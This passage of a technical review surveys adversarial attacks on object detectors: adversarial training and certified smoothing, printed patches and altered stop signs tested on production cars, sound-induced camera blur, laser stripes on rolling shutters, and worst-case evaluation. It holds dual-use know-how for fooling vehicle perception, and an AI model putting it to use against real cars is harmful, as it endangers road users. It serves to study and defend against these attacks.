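Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones restored little accuracy and greatly reduced protection. The YOLOv3 results clearly support this. The case is weaker for Faster R-CNN, where training on 25% OSFD images instead of 100% raised clean AP from 74.5 to 77.8 and lowered AP under OSFD from 67.4 to 58.0. An engineer who expects few attacks might accept that trade-off.

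### Old attacks on new parameters

These scores may overstate the protection. The paper doesn't report recomputing the attacks after training. If the group reused images computed on the original detectors, each defended detector was tested only against a transferred attack. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised YOLOv3's AP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector's adaptation to VOC photographs, but AP would also rise if the attack no longer matched the detector's parameters.

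Mądry's method requires recomputing the attacks at every training step, which would be slow. CAA takes 84 seconds per image, so one pass through 5,000 images would take nearly five days on the graphics card the group used.

Zhou and colleagues had much less success with adversarial training. They applied it to five detectors, and it barely weakened NumbOD. They don't say which attack they used to make the training images, so the two results are hard to compare. The decisive test of Winter's mixture would be a new white-box attack on the detector trained on it.

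### From attacks to corruptions

A detector trained on attacks might also cope better with noise, blur or fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training helped image classifiers handle noise and most blurs but made them worse in fog and at low contrast.

They explain the pattern by spatial frequency. High frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the image. Suppose an attack adds 4 levels to one pixel, subtracts 4 from the next, and so on, while fog adds 40 levels everywhere. A network that averages neighbouring pixels removes the attack but keeps the fog. Adversarial training pushes a classifier toward such averaging and makes it rely more on broad patterns of light and dark. This helps when noise or blur damages the fine detail, but fog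 and low contrast alter the broad patterns.

Kotyan and Vargas ran a partial test on a detector, training Faster R-CNN on BDD100K's driving scenes with an attacked copy of each image. Their loss trains the network to detect objects correctly in both versions of an image and to compute similar features for both, while keeping the features of different images apart. The table shows AP on clean images and under some of the 19 corruptions they tested, averaged over severity levels.

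| Images | Standard training | Training with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Defocus blur | 27.9 | 37.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| Fog | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 28.0 |
| All 19 corruptions | 31.1 | 36.7 |

Noise, blur and fog follow the pattern that Yin's group found, but contrast does the opposite. One possible reason is that this kind of training often includes random colour changes, which may have taught the detector to handle low contrast directly. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that snow and fog got worse because they differ most from the attacks used in training and can hide small objects.

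The rise in clean AP is unusual, since adversarial training normally lowers it, as it did for SSD in Mao and colleagues' study. The new training procedure may therefore have improved the detector in ways unrelated to attacks. Kotyan and Vargas report no scores under attack, so their results don't show whether the detector that handles noise better also withstands attacks better.

### A guarantee from random noise

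Unlike adversarial training, median smoothing offers assurance against untried attacks, provided they make only small changes to the image. Chiang, Curry and colleagues introduced the method for detectors in 2020, and Winter's group describes it as the first certified defence for object detection that works with any detector and needs no training.

The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and runs the detector on each copy. For every number in the output, such as the position of a box's left edge, it reports the median over all copies. Let q(p) be the value below which a share p of the results lie. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most r, the new median must stay between

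q(Φ(−r/σ)) and q(Φ(r/σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reasoning resembles the link between errors in noise and distance to the boundary. Moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the median can't move far.

For r = σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the detector places the left edge of a car between pixels 102 and 110 in 68% of the copies, with 16% on each side, no attack of length σ can move the median outside that range.

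The guarantee covers only very small changes. With σ = 64 levels and r = σ, it allows an attacker to change 64 colour values by 8 levels each. Spread over all 1,228,800 values of a 640 by 640 image, the permitted change is about 0.06 levels per value. An FGSM attack that moves every value by 8 levels is nearly 140 times as large by the same measure. A larger r is possible, but the limits then move towards the most extreme results, roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles for r = 3σ. These limits are hard to estimate and may be too far apart to be useful.

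More noise extends the guarantee but makes detection harder. Noise of 64 levels is close to severity 4 on the corruption benchmark, where YOLO-World lost most of its accuracy. With σ = 8, the detector would lose much less accuracy, but for r = σ the guarantee would cover a change of 8 levels to just one colour value. A program that removes noise before detection can recover some accuracy without invalidating the guarantee.

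Detectors pose a further difficulty because the number of boxes varies between copies. The method has to put the boxes in a fixed order before it can take medians. If the boxes are sorted from left to right and one noisy copy misses the first car, every later box moves up one place, and the percentiles spread apart. The method is also slow, since a detector that processes 50 images per second would need 20 seconds to examine 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph.

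## Printed patches and altered road signs

The attacks in the last section changed the values in an image file. An attacker who can't access the file has to change the scene instead, usually by placing a printed patch where the camera will see it. The patch covers only one region of the image, but it can change the pixels there as strongly as the attacker likes. Its appearance in the image depends on things the attacker doesn't control, such as the car's position, the light, the printer and the camera.

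In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and found that many still fooled an image classifier. But they barely varied the distance or angle, whereas a camera in a moving car captures a sign from many positions. In 2017, two research groups disagreed over whether such attacks could work on detectors.

### Stop signs filmed from a moving car

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked a YOLO detector with altered stop signs. They computed the changes on 100 photographs of real signs, with FGSM shifting each colour value by 51 levels, far more than a digital attack needs. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table shows the share of prints that YOLO detected.

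| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterated FGSM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

The iterated attack more than halved detection at 0.5 m, but no attack lowered it noticeably at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues explain that the camera can't resolve the fine pattern from further away. If a sign shrinks from 300 pixels wide to 100, each pixel blends what nine pixels showed before. But YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, so the attacks had few detections to remove.

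Lu and colleagues then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. The group argued that a car could usually make the right decision by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They acknowledged that their attack was inefficient, because it tried to suppress all of YOLO's outputs instead of only those for the stop sign.

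### Why a sign that fools a classifier may not fool a detector

Evtimov, Eykholt and others made stop signs that fooled road-sign classifiers from many distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

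Lu's group attributes this to how the classifier's images were prepared. Each image was cropped to the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, so the sign probably filled the frame whatever its distance. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are rarely exact. If a box 64 pixels wide sits 6 pixels too far left, the pattern appears almost a tenth of a box width away from where the attacker expected it. The detector also processes the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

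### One pattern for many views

By the end of 2017, both groups had made signs that fooled detectors. They did so by optimising a single pattern for many views at once. Let S be the detector's highest confidence that an image contains a stop sign, and v(δ) the image in which a sign with pattern δ appears at the distance, angle, position and brightness of view v. The attacker looks for

min over δ of the average over v of S(v(δ))

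Suppose a detector reports a sign when its confidence exceeds 0.25. One pattern lowers the confidence to 0.05 in one view but leaves it at 0.9 in four others, for an average of 0.73. Another lowers it to 0.2 in all five. An attacker who optimises only for the first view would choose the first pattern, which fails when the car moves to any of the other four. Minimising the average confidence over all five views favours the second pattern, which keeps the sign hidden as the car moves between them.

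Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended their classifier attack to object detectors. The earlier attack already accounted for distance, angle and lighting. For detectors, they also varied the sign's position and rotation within the scene, because patterns fitted to one position failed when the sign moved. They also favoured smoother patterns, which worked from further away.

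*Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), a first report on this work, stated that YOLO missed the sign "in almost all the frames" of a video and detected it only from about a metre away. The exact counts in the 2018 paper are less extreme. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign. Filming started about 9 metres away. The poster covered the whole sign, and the stickers were two bars across it.

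| Detector | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The group computed the patterns on YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN show how well the patterns transfer to another detector. The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so some of the misses might have occurred even without the patterns.

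The danger an attack poses on the road depends on how the car combines detections across frames. If a detector misses a sign in 72.5% of frames, a car that relies on a majority vote will usually miss it, but one that accepts a single detection will probably find it. Eykholt and colleagues expected real systems to rely on a majority, and left open whether the attack would work against a complete driving system.

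They also made stickers that cause false detections. When they put several on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### How distance and background change the result

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised three patterns on frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. All three hid the sign from Faster R-CNN almost completely when pasted digitally into video frames, but only the most heavily altered one made a large difference when printed. Faster R-CNN detected that printed sign in 37% of frames and a real sign nearby in 74%, although the real sign was smaller and therefore harder to detect. The next table combines the paper's counts for this printed sign by distance and background.

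| Background | Sign | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | altered | 0% | 20% | 44% |
| Trees | real | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Sky | altered | 25% | 12% | 94% |
| Sky | real | 39% | 58% | 88% |

The altered sign was hard to detect in front of trees, even at close range. Against the sky, the detector found it at close range slightly more often than it found the real sign. The attack would therefore work better on a sign with trees behind it, or in a place where a car has to react while the sign is still far away.

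Lu's group also printed the pattern in a bright and a dark version. Faster R-CNN detected the bright one in 23% of frames and the dark one in 50%. Much of this difference may come from the filming conditions rather than the pattern's brightness, because the detector also found the real sign less often in the videos of the bright version (51% of frames, compared with 94% for the dark one). Relative to the real sign, the bright version reduced detections by 55% and the dark one by 46%.

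The printed pattern was conspicuous, but it withstood image processing. Halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again restored every detection when the attack had been computed on a single photograph. The same processing did not help with the printed sign, for which Faster R-CNN's detections fell from 78 of 209 frames to 72.

### Light, angle and size indoors

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh of Graz University of Technology tested a patch that suppresses detections of nearby objects without covering them. They placed it in an indoor scene with objects such as a cup, a potted plant and a tennis racket, and measured YOLOv3's AP while changing one condition at a time.

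Larger patches suppressed more detections. In digital tests on the tennis racket, the patch stopped working when its edge was more than about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. The printed patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees around two axes, but failed when rotated more than 20 degrees around the third, which appears to be the camera's line of sight.

To test brightness, Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and varied the room's lighting from 4 to 61 lux. They plot AP against brightness but don't give a success rate for each level. In the brightest images, AP was the same with the printed patch as without it. Dimming the room hardly weakened the patch. A patch pasted into the images digitally worked equally well across the whole range.

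Overexposure probably stops the printed patch from working by erasing its pattern, just as tripling the brightness of COCO images erased detail in their brighter parts. Most cameras adjust their exposure to sunlight, even though it is hundreds of times brighter than 61 lux, so overexposure is more likely when the light changes suddenly, such as at the end of a tunnel.

The result for dim light doesn't show that a patch would work on a dark road. The exposure was fixed, so the images mainly became darker. At night, a camera also amplifies noise or exposes for longer, which can hide the pattern. In their own tests, Eykholt's group noticed that the altered signs could fail in poor lighting, at long distances and at sharp viewing angles because the camera lost the pattern's details.

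Printed and digital patches differed most clearly under coloured light. In one comparison, YOLOv3's average precision (AP) was 40 with a real coloured lamp and 14 when software imitated the lamp's effect, so the digital test made the patch look much more effective. The printed patch failed under light with hues between about 200 and 300 degrees (blue to magenta). One likely reason is that ink can reflect only the light that reaches it, so under a blue lamp the patch's red and green areas both look dark and lose their contrast.

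### The same street in every kind of weather

Outdoor tests are hard to compare because shadows and clouds change between runs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the driving simulator CARLA, which can show the same street with and without an attack while keeping the camera position, weather and sun position fixed. The benchmark covers 48 detectors and 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs. Objects covered with random patterns serve as a second control, since any unusual surface might confuse a detector.

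Lian and colleagues define attack success as

1 − (score with the attack) / (score without it)

A patch attack's success rate can be measured as the percentage by which it lowers a detector's AP or recall. Suppose a detector finds 80% of ordinary cars in clear weather and 50% in fog, but only 40% of patched cars in both conditions. The attack's success rate is 50% in clear weather and 20% in fog, because fog already hides many of the cars that the patch would have hidden. Researchers who didn't test unpatched cars in fog would attribute the fog's effect to the patch.

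A simulator can isolate the effect of weather or sun position, but its results depend on how accurately it reproduces paint, ink and cameras. The Graz experiment with coloured light shows how large the error can be when software changes the colours.

### Patterns added to the camera feed

Distance is less of a problem for an attacker who can alter the camera's output. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO used TOG's vanishing attack to compute one pattern for a whole video frame (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 8 levels. They computed it on infrared videos of military and civilian vehicles 1,500 metres away, then added it to videos taken at other distances. The table shows a YOLOv3 detector's AP at an overlap of 0.50 for some of these videos.

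| Distance | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86 | 9 |
| 2,000 m | 81 | 5 |
| 2,500 m | 69 | 15 |
| 3,500 m | 50 | 8 |
| 4,500 m | 10 | 0 |

AP averaged over the seven distances tested fell from 55 to 7, while random noise with the same limit left it at 55. The abstract reports a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median reduction in the paper's figures for these distances is 90%.

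These results provide little evidence about printed patches, although the paper calls the pattern a patch. The pattern stays the same size in the image while the vehicle looks smaller with distance. A pattern printed on a sign would look smaller too, which defeated the early attacks on stop signs. The TNO attack therefore avoids the problem that optimising over many views was meant to solve, but it requires access to the camera or its data.

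Even with this access, the pattern was much less effective outside the conditions it was computed for. In a related test, a pattern computed on daytime infrared video reduced AP by 97% on that type of video, but by only 39% on nighttime infrared video and 29% on ordinary daylight video. Van Lier and colleagues had trained a separate detector for each type of video, so the weaker effect reflects differences in both the images and the detector.

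### Traffic signs and production cars

Drivers depend on a car's complete system, of which the detector is only one part. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both.

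Wang's group recreated the published attacks RP2 (Eykholt's method), SIB and FTE. They computed each on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because they had no access to the cars' software. This gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

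| Car and sign | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other research models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

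Three runs per combination leave much uncertainty, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 20. But the attacks failed in all 84 of the other runs, so they are unlikely to work well on these cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but the group tested only one model from each of four brands, so the true share could be much smaller.

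### Cars that remember signs

Wang's group found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while Car 1 did not store it.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability

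pⁿ

If the system remembers any sign it has detected, an attack that hides a sign must succeed in every frame. With a success rate of p = 0.9 per frame and n = 10 frames, the probability of this is pⁿ, or only 35%. Memory makes inventing a sign easier, because one false detection is enough. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a false sign detected in only 10% of frames would still register in 65% of approaches. These figures assume that frames are independent. In practice, a pattern that works in one frame will probably also work in the next, but memory still makes it easier to invent signs than to hide them.

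Earlier studies usually averaged success over frames or ranges of distance. Wang and colleagues report that some attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% by these measures succeed at most 6.6% of the time when the measure accounts for memory, even if the attacker has the model's parameters.

However, memory doesn't fully explain the results in the cars. Car 1 has no memory for stop signs but was never fooled, while Car 2 was fooled despite having one. The attacks may transfer poorly to most commercial detectors, as many digital attacks do between research models. Testing the same detector with its memory on and off would separate the two effects.

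The test conditions may also have affected the results, since all the runs took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it many chances to detect the sign. At 30 miles per hour it takes less than 4 seconds, so an attack would need to work for a shorter time, though motion blur could make the pattern less effective.

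### The risk from patches and the risk from weather

For most drivers on most days, darkness and weather are much more likely than patch attacks to cause a missed object. They affect every camera exposed to them, whereas an attacker needs physical access to a suitable place, a pattern that works on the car's system, and lighting that lets the camera resolve it. A manufacturer can also estimate how often its cars will drive at night or in fog and collect images from those conditions. It can't estimate the frequency of patch attacks the same way, because that depends on what people choose to do.

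A patch can do more harm than fog at one particular place. Fog may hide a stop sign in some frames and reveal it as the car gets closer, but a successful patch could make every car with the same software miss that sign each time it passes. Average precision would barely change. If a test set contains 1,000 stop signs and a patch hides one, recall for the class falls by only 0.1 percentage points, even if that sign is at a dangerous junction.

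Bad weather gives only limited protection against patches. It can obscure the printed pattern, but it also obscures the sign, and an attacker can choose a location where the weather is usually good. An attacker could also cover or remove the sign, which would work on any car. The main difference with a patch is that people can still read the sign, so they may not report it, and an attentive driver would still stop. A patch is therefore more dangerous when a car acts on signs without a driver watching the road.

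## Image-wide changes caused by an attacker

An attacker can disturb the whole image by making the camera blur its pictures or by shining a flickering light at the sensor. These methods give the attacker only a few settings to control, whereas FGSM and PGD alter each colour value separately. The blur or flicker may look like an ordinary fault.

### Blur caused by sound

Many cameras have a stabiliser that measures the camera's movement with inertial sensors and compensates by shifting the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that sound at certain pitches can make the tiny moving part inside an inertial sensor vibrate, which gives a false reading of movement. The stabiliser then compensates for the false movement and blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

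Each pixel of a motion-blurred image is the average of the pixels along the path of movement. Suppose a lamp post 2 pixels wide has a value of 40 and the wall behind it 140. A horizontal blur of 10 pixels turns the post into a wide smear with a value of 120, so its contrast falls from 100 levels to 20. A vertical blur of the same length would leave most of the post unchanged. The direction of the blur therefore affects which objects the detector misses.

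Ji and colleagues describe the blur with four numbers: the false accelerations along three axes and a false rotation. They search for harmful values with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of earlier tries to choose the next one. The search needs only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. It favours weak blur, which is easier to cause with sound.

The group first simulated the blur on 400 driving photographs from BDD100K and KITTI. They then mounted a phone in a moving car, with a speaker about 10 cm from the phone, and ran Faster R-CNN on the phone's videos. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

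| Aim | Simulation, any relevant error | Simulation, chosen class | Phone in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | – | 98.3% |
| Invent an object | 87.9% | 37.9% and 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Change a label | 95.1% | 20.5% and 30.6% | 43.1% |

In the first column, the attack succeeds if it invents any object that matters to a driver, or changes a relevant object into an irrelevant one or the reverse. The second column gives Faster R-CNN's results on BDD100K and KITTI when the attack had to produce one particular class, such as "bus". The tests in the car also required a particular class, and the attack did at least as well there as in the second column. The fall from 87.9% to 43.7% therefore doesn't mean that the attack lost half its strength outside the simulation.

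The car results come from only 12 videos, one for each of the three aims in four places. Success varied widely. The attack made the detector report a nonexistent bus in 75.7% of frames at a crossroads, but a nonexistent truck in only 17.1% of frames on a city street. Before recording, Ji and colleagues computed the blur settings from a clear picture of each scene. An attacker outside the car might not be able to get such a picture in time.

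The high rates for hiding objects are weak evidence that the search helps, because severe motion blur on the corruption benchmark removed most of YOLO-World's AP even though nobody had chosen it to defeat that detector. A fair control would apply random blur of the same strength to the same photographs. Making the detector report a chosen object that isn't there is better evidence of the attacker's control, because the blur has to combine nearby colours into something the detector recognises.

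Ji's group didn't attack a vehicle's own cameras, and they say it isn't clear which products are at risk. To protect against the attack, they suggest shielding the inertial sensors from sound, filtering their signals, listening for the attack with a microphone, and checking the camera against other sensors such as radar.

### A weaker result without a stabiliser

Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, tested lower-pitched sound on a webcam without a stabiliser. They fixed the webcam to a speaker, pointed it at a monitor showing 100 COCO images, and ran YOLO11 on the videos. At the two most harmful pitch ranges, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by more than 7%.

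These losses are much smaller than those in *Poltergeist*. The webcam had no stabiliser to disrupt, and the group played the same tones for every image instead of searching for the most harmful blur for each one. The two studies also used different measures. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a confident false box raises the rate, and an object the detector misses completely may not lower it.

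The paper argues that attacks using low-pitched sound could work from further away than those using ultrasound, because low-pitched sound travels better. Its experiment can't confirm this, since the speaker shook the webcam directly.

### Stripes of light

Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes an image one row at a time. If a light flickers during the exposure, only some rows receive the extra light, so bright stripes cross the picture. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used a flickering laser to produce such stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tested, but couldn't do so on a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once.

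To measure the effect on detectors, the group recorded stripes with a surveillance camera and overlaid them on frames from driving and surveillance videos. Many narrow stripes made the detectors miss more objects than a few wide ones that lit the same total area. With narrow stripes and the exposure of a cloudy day, SSD lost 82% of the objects it had found in the original frames, and Faster R-CNN lost 51%. At the strongest setting, the losses reached about 90% for SSD and about 65% for Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a lower maximum of 75%.

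Köhler and colleagues calculated these percentages by comparing the detector's output on each attacked frame with its output on the clean frame, so the percentages are not falls in AP. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the attacked frame overlapped its original box by more than 0.5. An object therefore counted as hidden if its box moved a long way, but not if the box stayed in place with a wrong label.

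Narrow stripes probably do more harm than an even glare because they add many false edges, while glare mostly changes overall brightness. They are also harder to detect than a steady light that blinds the camera. In one test, a simple comparison of consecutive frames, set to raise no false alarms, caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. A small network added to the detector did far better, correctly classifying 98.8% to 99.6% of frames as attacked or clean. But it was trained on stripes from the same camera, so it might do worse on stripes from another.

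Low light limits this attack because longer exposures spread each flash over more rows. Suppose a camera reads 1,000 rows in 1/30 of a second, so each row starts about 33 microseconds after the one above. If each row's exposure lasts 200 microseconds, a very brief flash affects about 6 rows. If the exposure lasts 1/60 of a second, as it might at dusk, the same flash affects about 500 rows, and fine stripes are impossible. The group didn't model how a camera's automatic exposure would respond to the laser.

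*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes striped light that has a negligible effect on the detector that finds a sign but causes errors in the classifier that then reads it.

### The worst colour and brightness

An attacker with access to the image file can search for harmful image-wide changes without touching the camera. Hosseini and Poovendran's *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) shifts the hue (position on the colour wheel) of every pixel by one amount and the saturation (vividness) by another, leaving the brightness component unchanged. Objects keep their shapes, but how natural they look depends on how large the shifts are allowed to be. For example, shifting the hue by half a turn of the colour wheel makes a yellow bus blue.

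*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) added rotation, brightness and contrast. Its attack adjusts each setting in the direction that increases the loss, much as PGD adjusts pixels, and searches for the most harmful order in which to apply the changes. The table shows the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers as the attacker controls more settings.

| Changes available to the attacker | Ordinary training | Trained on per-pixel attacks | Trained on combined attacks |
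|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| All five settings | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| All five and a per-pixel attack | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The classifier trained on per-pixel attacks gained no protection against the five settings and was less accurate than the ordinary one in every row except the last. Training on combined attacks helped greatly but lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 points. Hsiung's group also compared ten leading defended classifiers and found that their rankings under standard per-pixel attacks and under combined attacks correlated at less than 0.4.

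These results are for classifiers, so they don't show how much AP a detector would lose at its worst colour setting. Related tasks have used similar methods for training. For example, *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) takes networks that estimate the colour of the light in a scene and trains them on the brightness levels that harm their estimates most.

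### Few settings and a million pixels

An attacker who can adjust only brightness has much less freedom than one who can adjust every pixel. If brightness rises by b levels everywhere, the loss changes by approximately

b · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where the g values are the gradient. With the gradient of 3, −1, 2 and 0 from the earlier example, raising every value by one level increases the loss by 4, while choosing each direction separately increases it by 6. In a large image, the positive and negative terms may cancel almost completely, and the attacker can't reverse the harmful ones individually. The attacker can compensate with larger changes, since a photograph can become much brighter or darker and still look natural.

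An attack is easier to search for when it has few settings. Three settings with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, and an attacker can try them all and check the detector's output each time. A 640 by 640 color image has 1,228,800 values, and even with only two choices for each, the number of combinations has about 370,000 digits. A per-pixel attack therefore needs a gradient or another efficient way to guide the search.

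Random search also works better when the attacker has only a few settings to vary. The most harmful of 1,000 random noise patterns would typically shift the loss only about three times as far as an ordinary one, while FGSM would shift it about 880 times as far in the idealised calculation. Among 1,000 random combinations of brightness, contrast and hue, a few may do far more harm than the rest because they erase an object's outline or give it an unfamiliar colour.

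A guided search can be even more effective at causing errors. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tested three YOLOv11 detectors that locate screws for a robot. The study added soft-edged spots of colour near the screws and didn't change the whole image, but its comparison of search methods is useful here. Seven numbers describe each spot, and no colour channel changes by more than 48 levels. The guided search and a random search each had 20,000 tries per run. The table gives the share of the resulting changes that caused an error.

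| Detector's training images | Guided, familiar images | Random, familiar images | Guided, new images | Random, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Also with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

The familiar images came from the detectors' own training sets, which probably made errors rarer, and only 25 images were new. The search also favored small, faint spots, so these percentages may understate what an attacker could do within the same limits.

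### Average and worst-case accuracy

The same disturbance can give very different results depending on who chooses its setting. Suppose an engineer tests two detectors at ten brightness factors and records the percentage of pedestrians each finds.

| Brightness factor | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84 | 74 |
| 0.4 | 87 | 77 |
| 0.6 | 89 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 83 |
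| 1.2 | 90 | 82 |
| 1.4 | 89 | 80 |
| 1.6 | 87 | 78 |
| 1.8 | 84 | 75 |
| 2.0 | 30 | 69 |
| Mean | 82 | 78 |
| Worst | 30 | 69 |

Detector A is better on average, but if an attacker doubles the brightness, A finds only 30% of pedestrians, while B still finds 69%. If the brightness instead varies naturally and doubles in only one frame in 1,000, with the other nine brightness factors equally common, A finds 87.7% of pedestrians overall. Doubled brightness is then too rare to lower A's average much, but an attacker can produce it at will.

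An attacker who can choose a different setting for each image may do more damage than one who must use the same setting for every image. Suppose a detector is tested on ten photographs, each showing one pedestrian, at ten brightness factors. It misses each pedestrian at only one factor, and that factor is different for every photograph. The detector then finds 90% of the pedestrians at every factor, so its mean accuracy and its accuracy at the worst factor are both 90%. An attacker who picks the factor at which the detector fails for each photograph reduces its accuracy to zero.

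Let S(x, θ) be the share of objects found in image x at setting θ. The three measures are

- average: mean over x and θ of S(x, θ)
- worst single setting: min over θ of [mean over x of S(x, θ)]
- worst setting for each image: mean over x of [min over θ of S(x, θ)]

If every setting is weighted equally, no measure can be higher than the one before it. *Poltergeist* is closest to the third measure because Ji and colleagues chose the blur for each scene. Köhler's group chose the number and width of the stripes in advance, but an attacker who can't see the camera's timing can't control where the stripes fall. Their results are therefore averages over stripe positions for a chosen number and width.

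To estimate a detector's reliability, an engineer should average its performance over disturbances, weighting each by how often it will occur in use. The corruption benchmark's mPC weights them equally, which is only a substitute for using those frequencies. To assess security, the engineer should search for the worst case among the disturbances an attacker could cause, choosing the disturbance's settings separately for each image if the attacker could do so.

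The measured worst case depends on which settings the engineer tests. Ten evenly spaced brightness factors can miss a narrow range where the detector fails, so it is worth searching more finely around the weakest settings. The lowest measured detection rate can also understate the true one by chance. If the detector's true rate is 80% at all ten settings, and the engineer tests each setting on a different sample of 100 objects, the lowest result will typically be about 74%. Testing the worst setting again on new images would correct this error.
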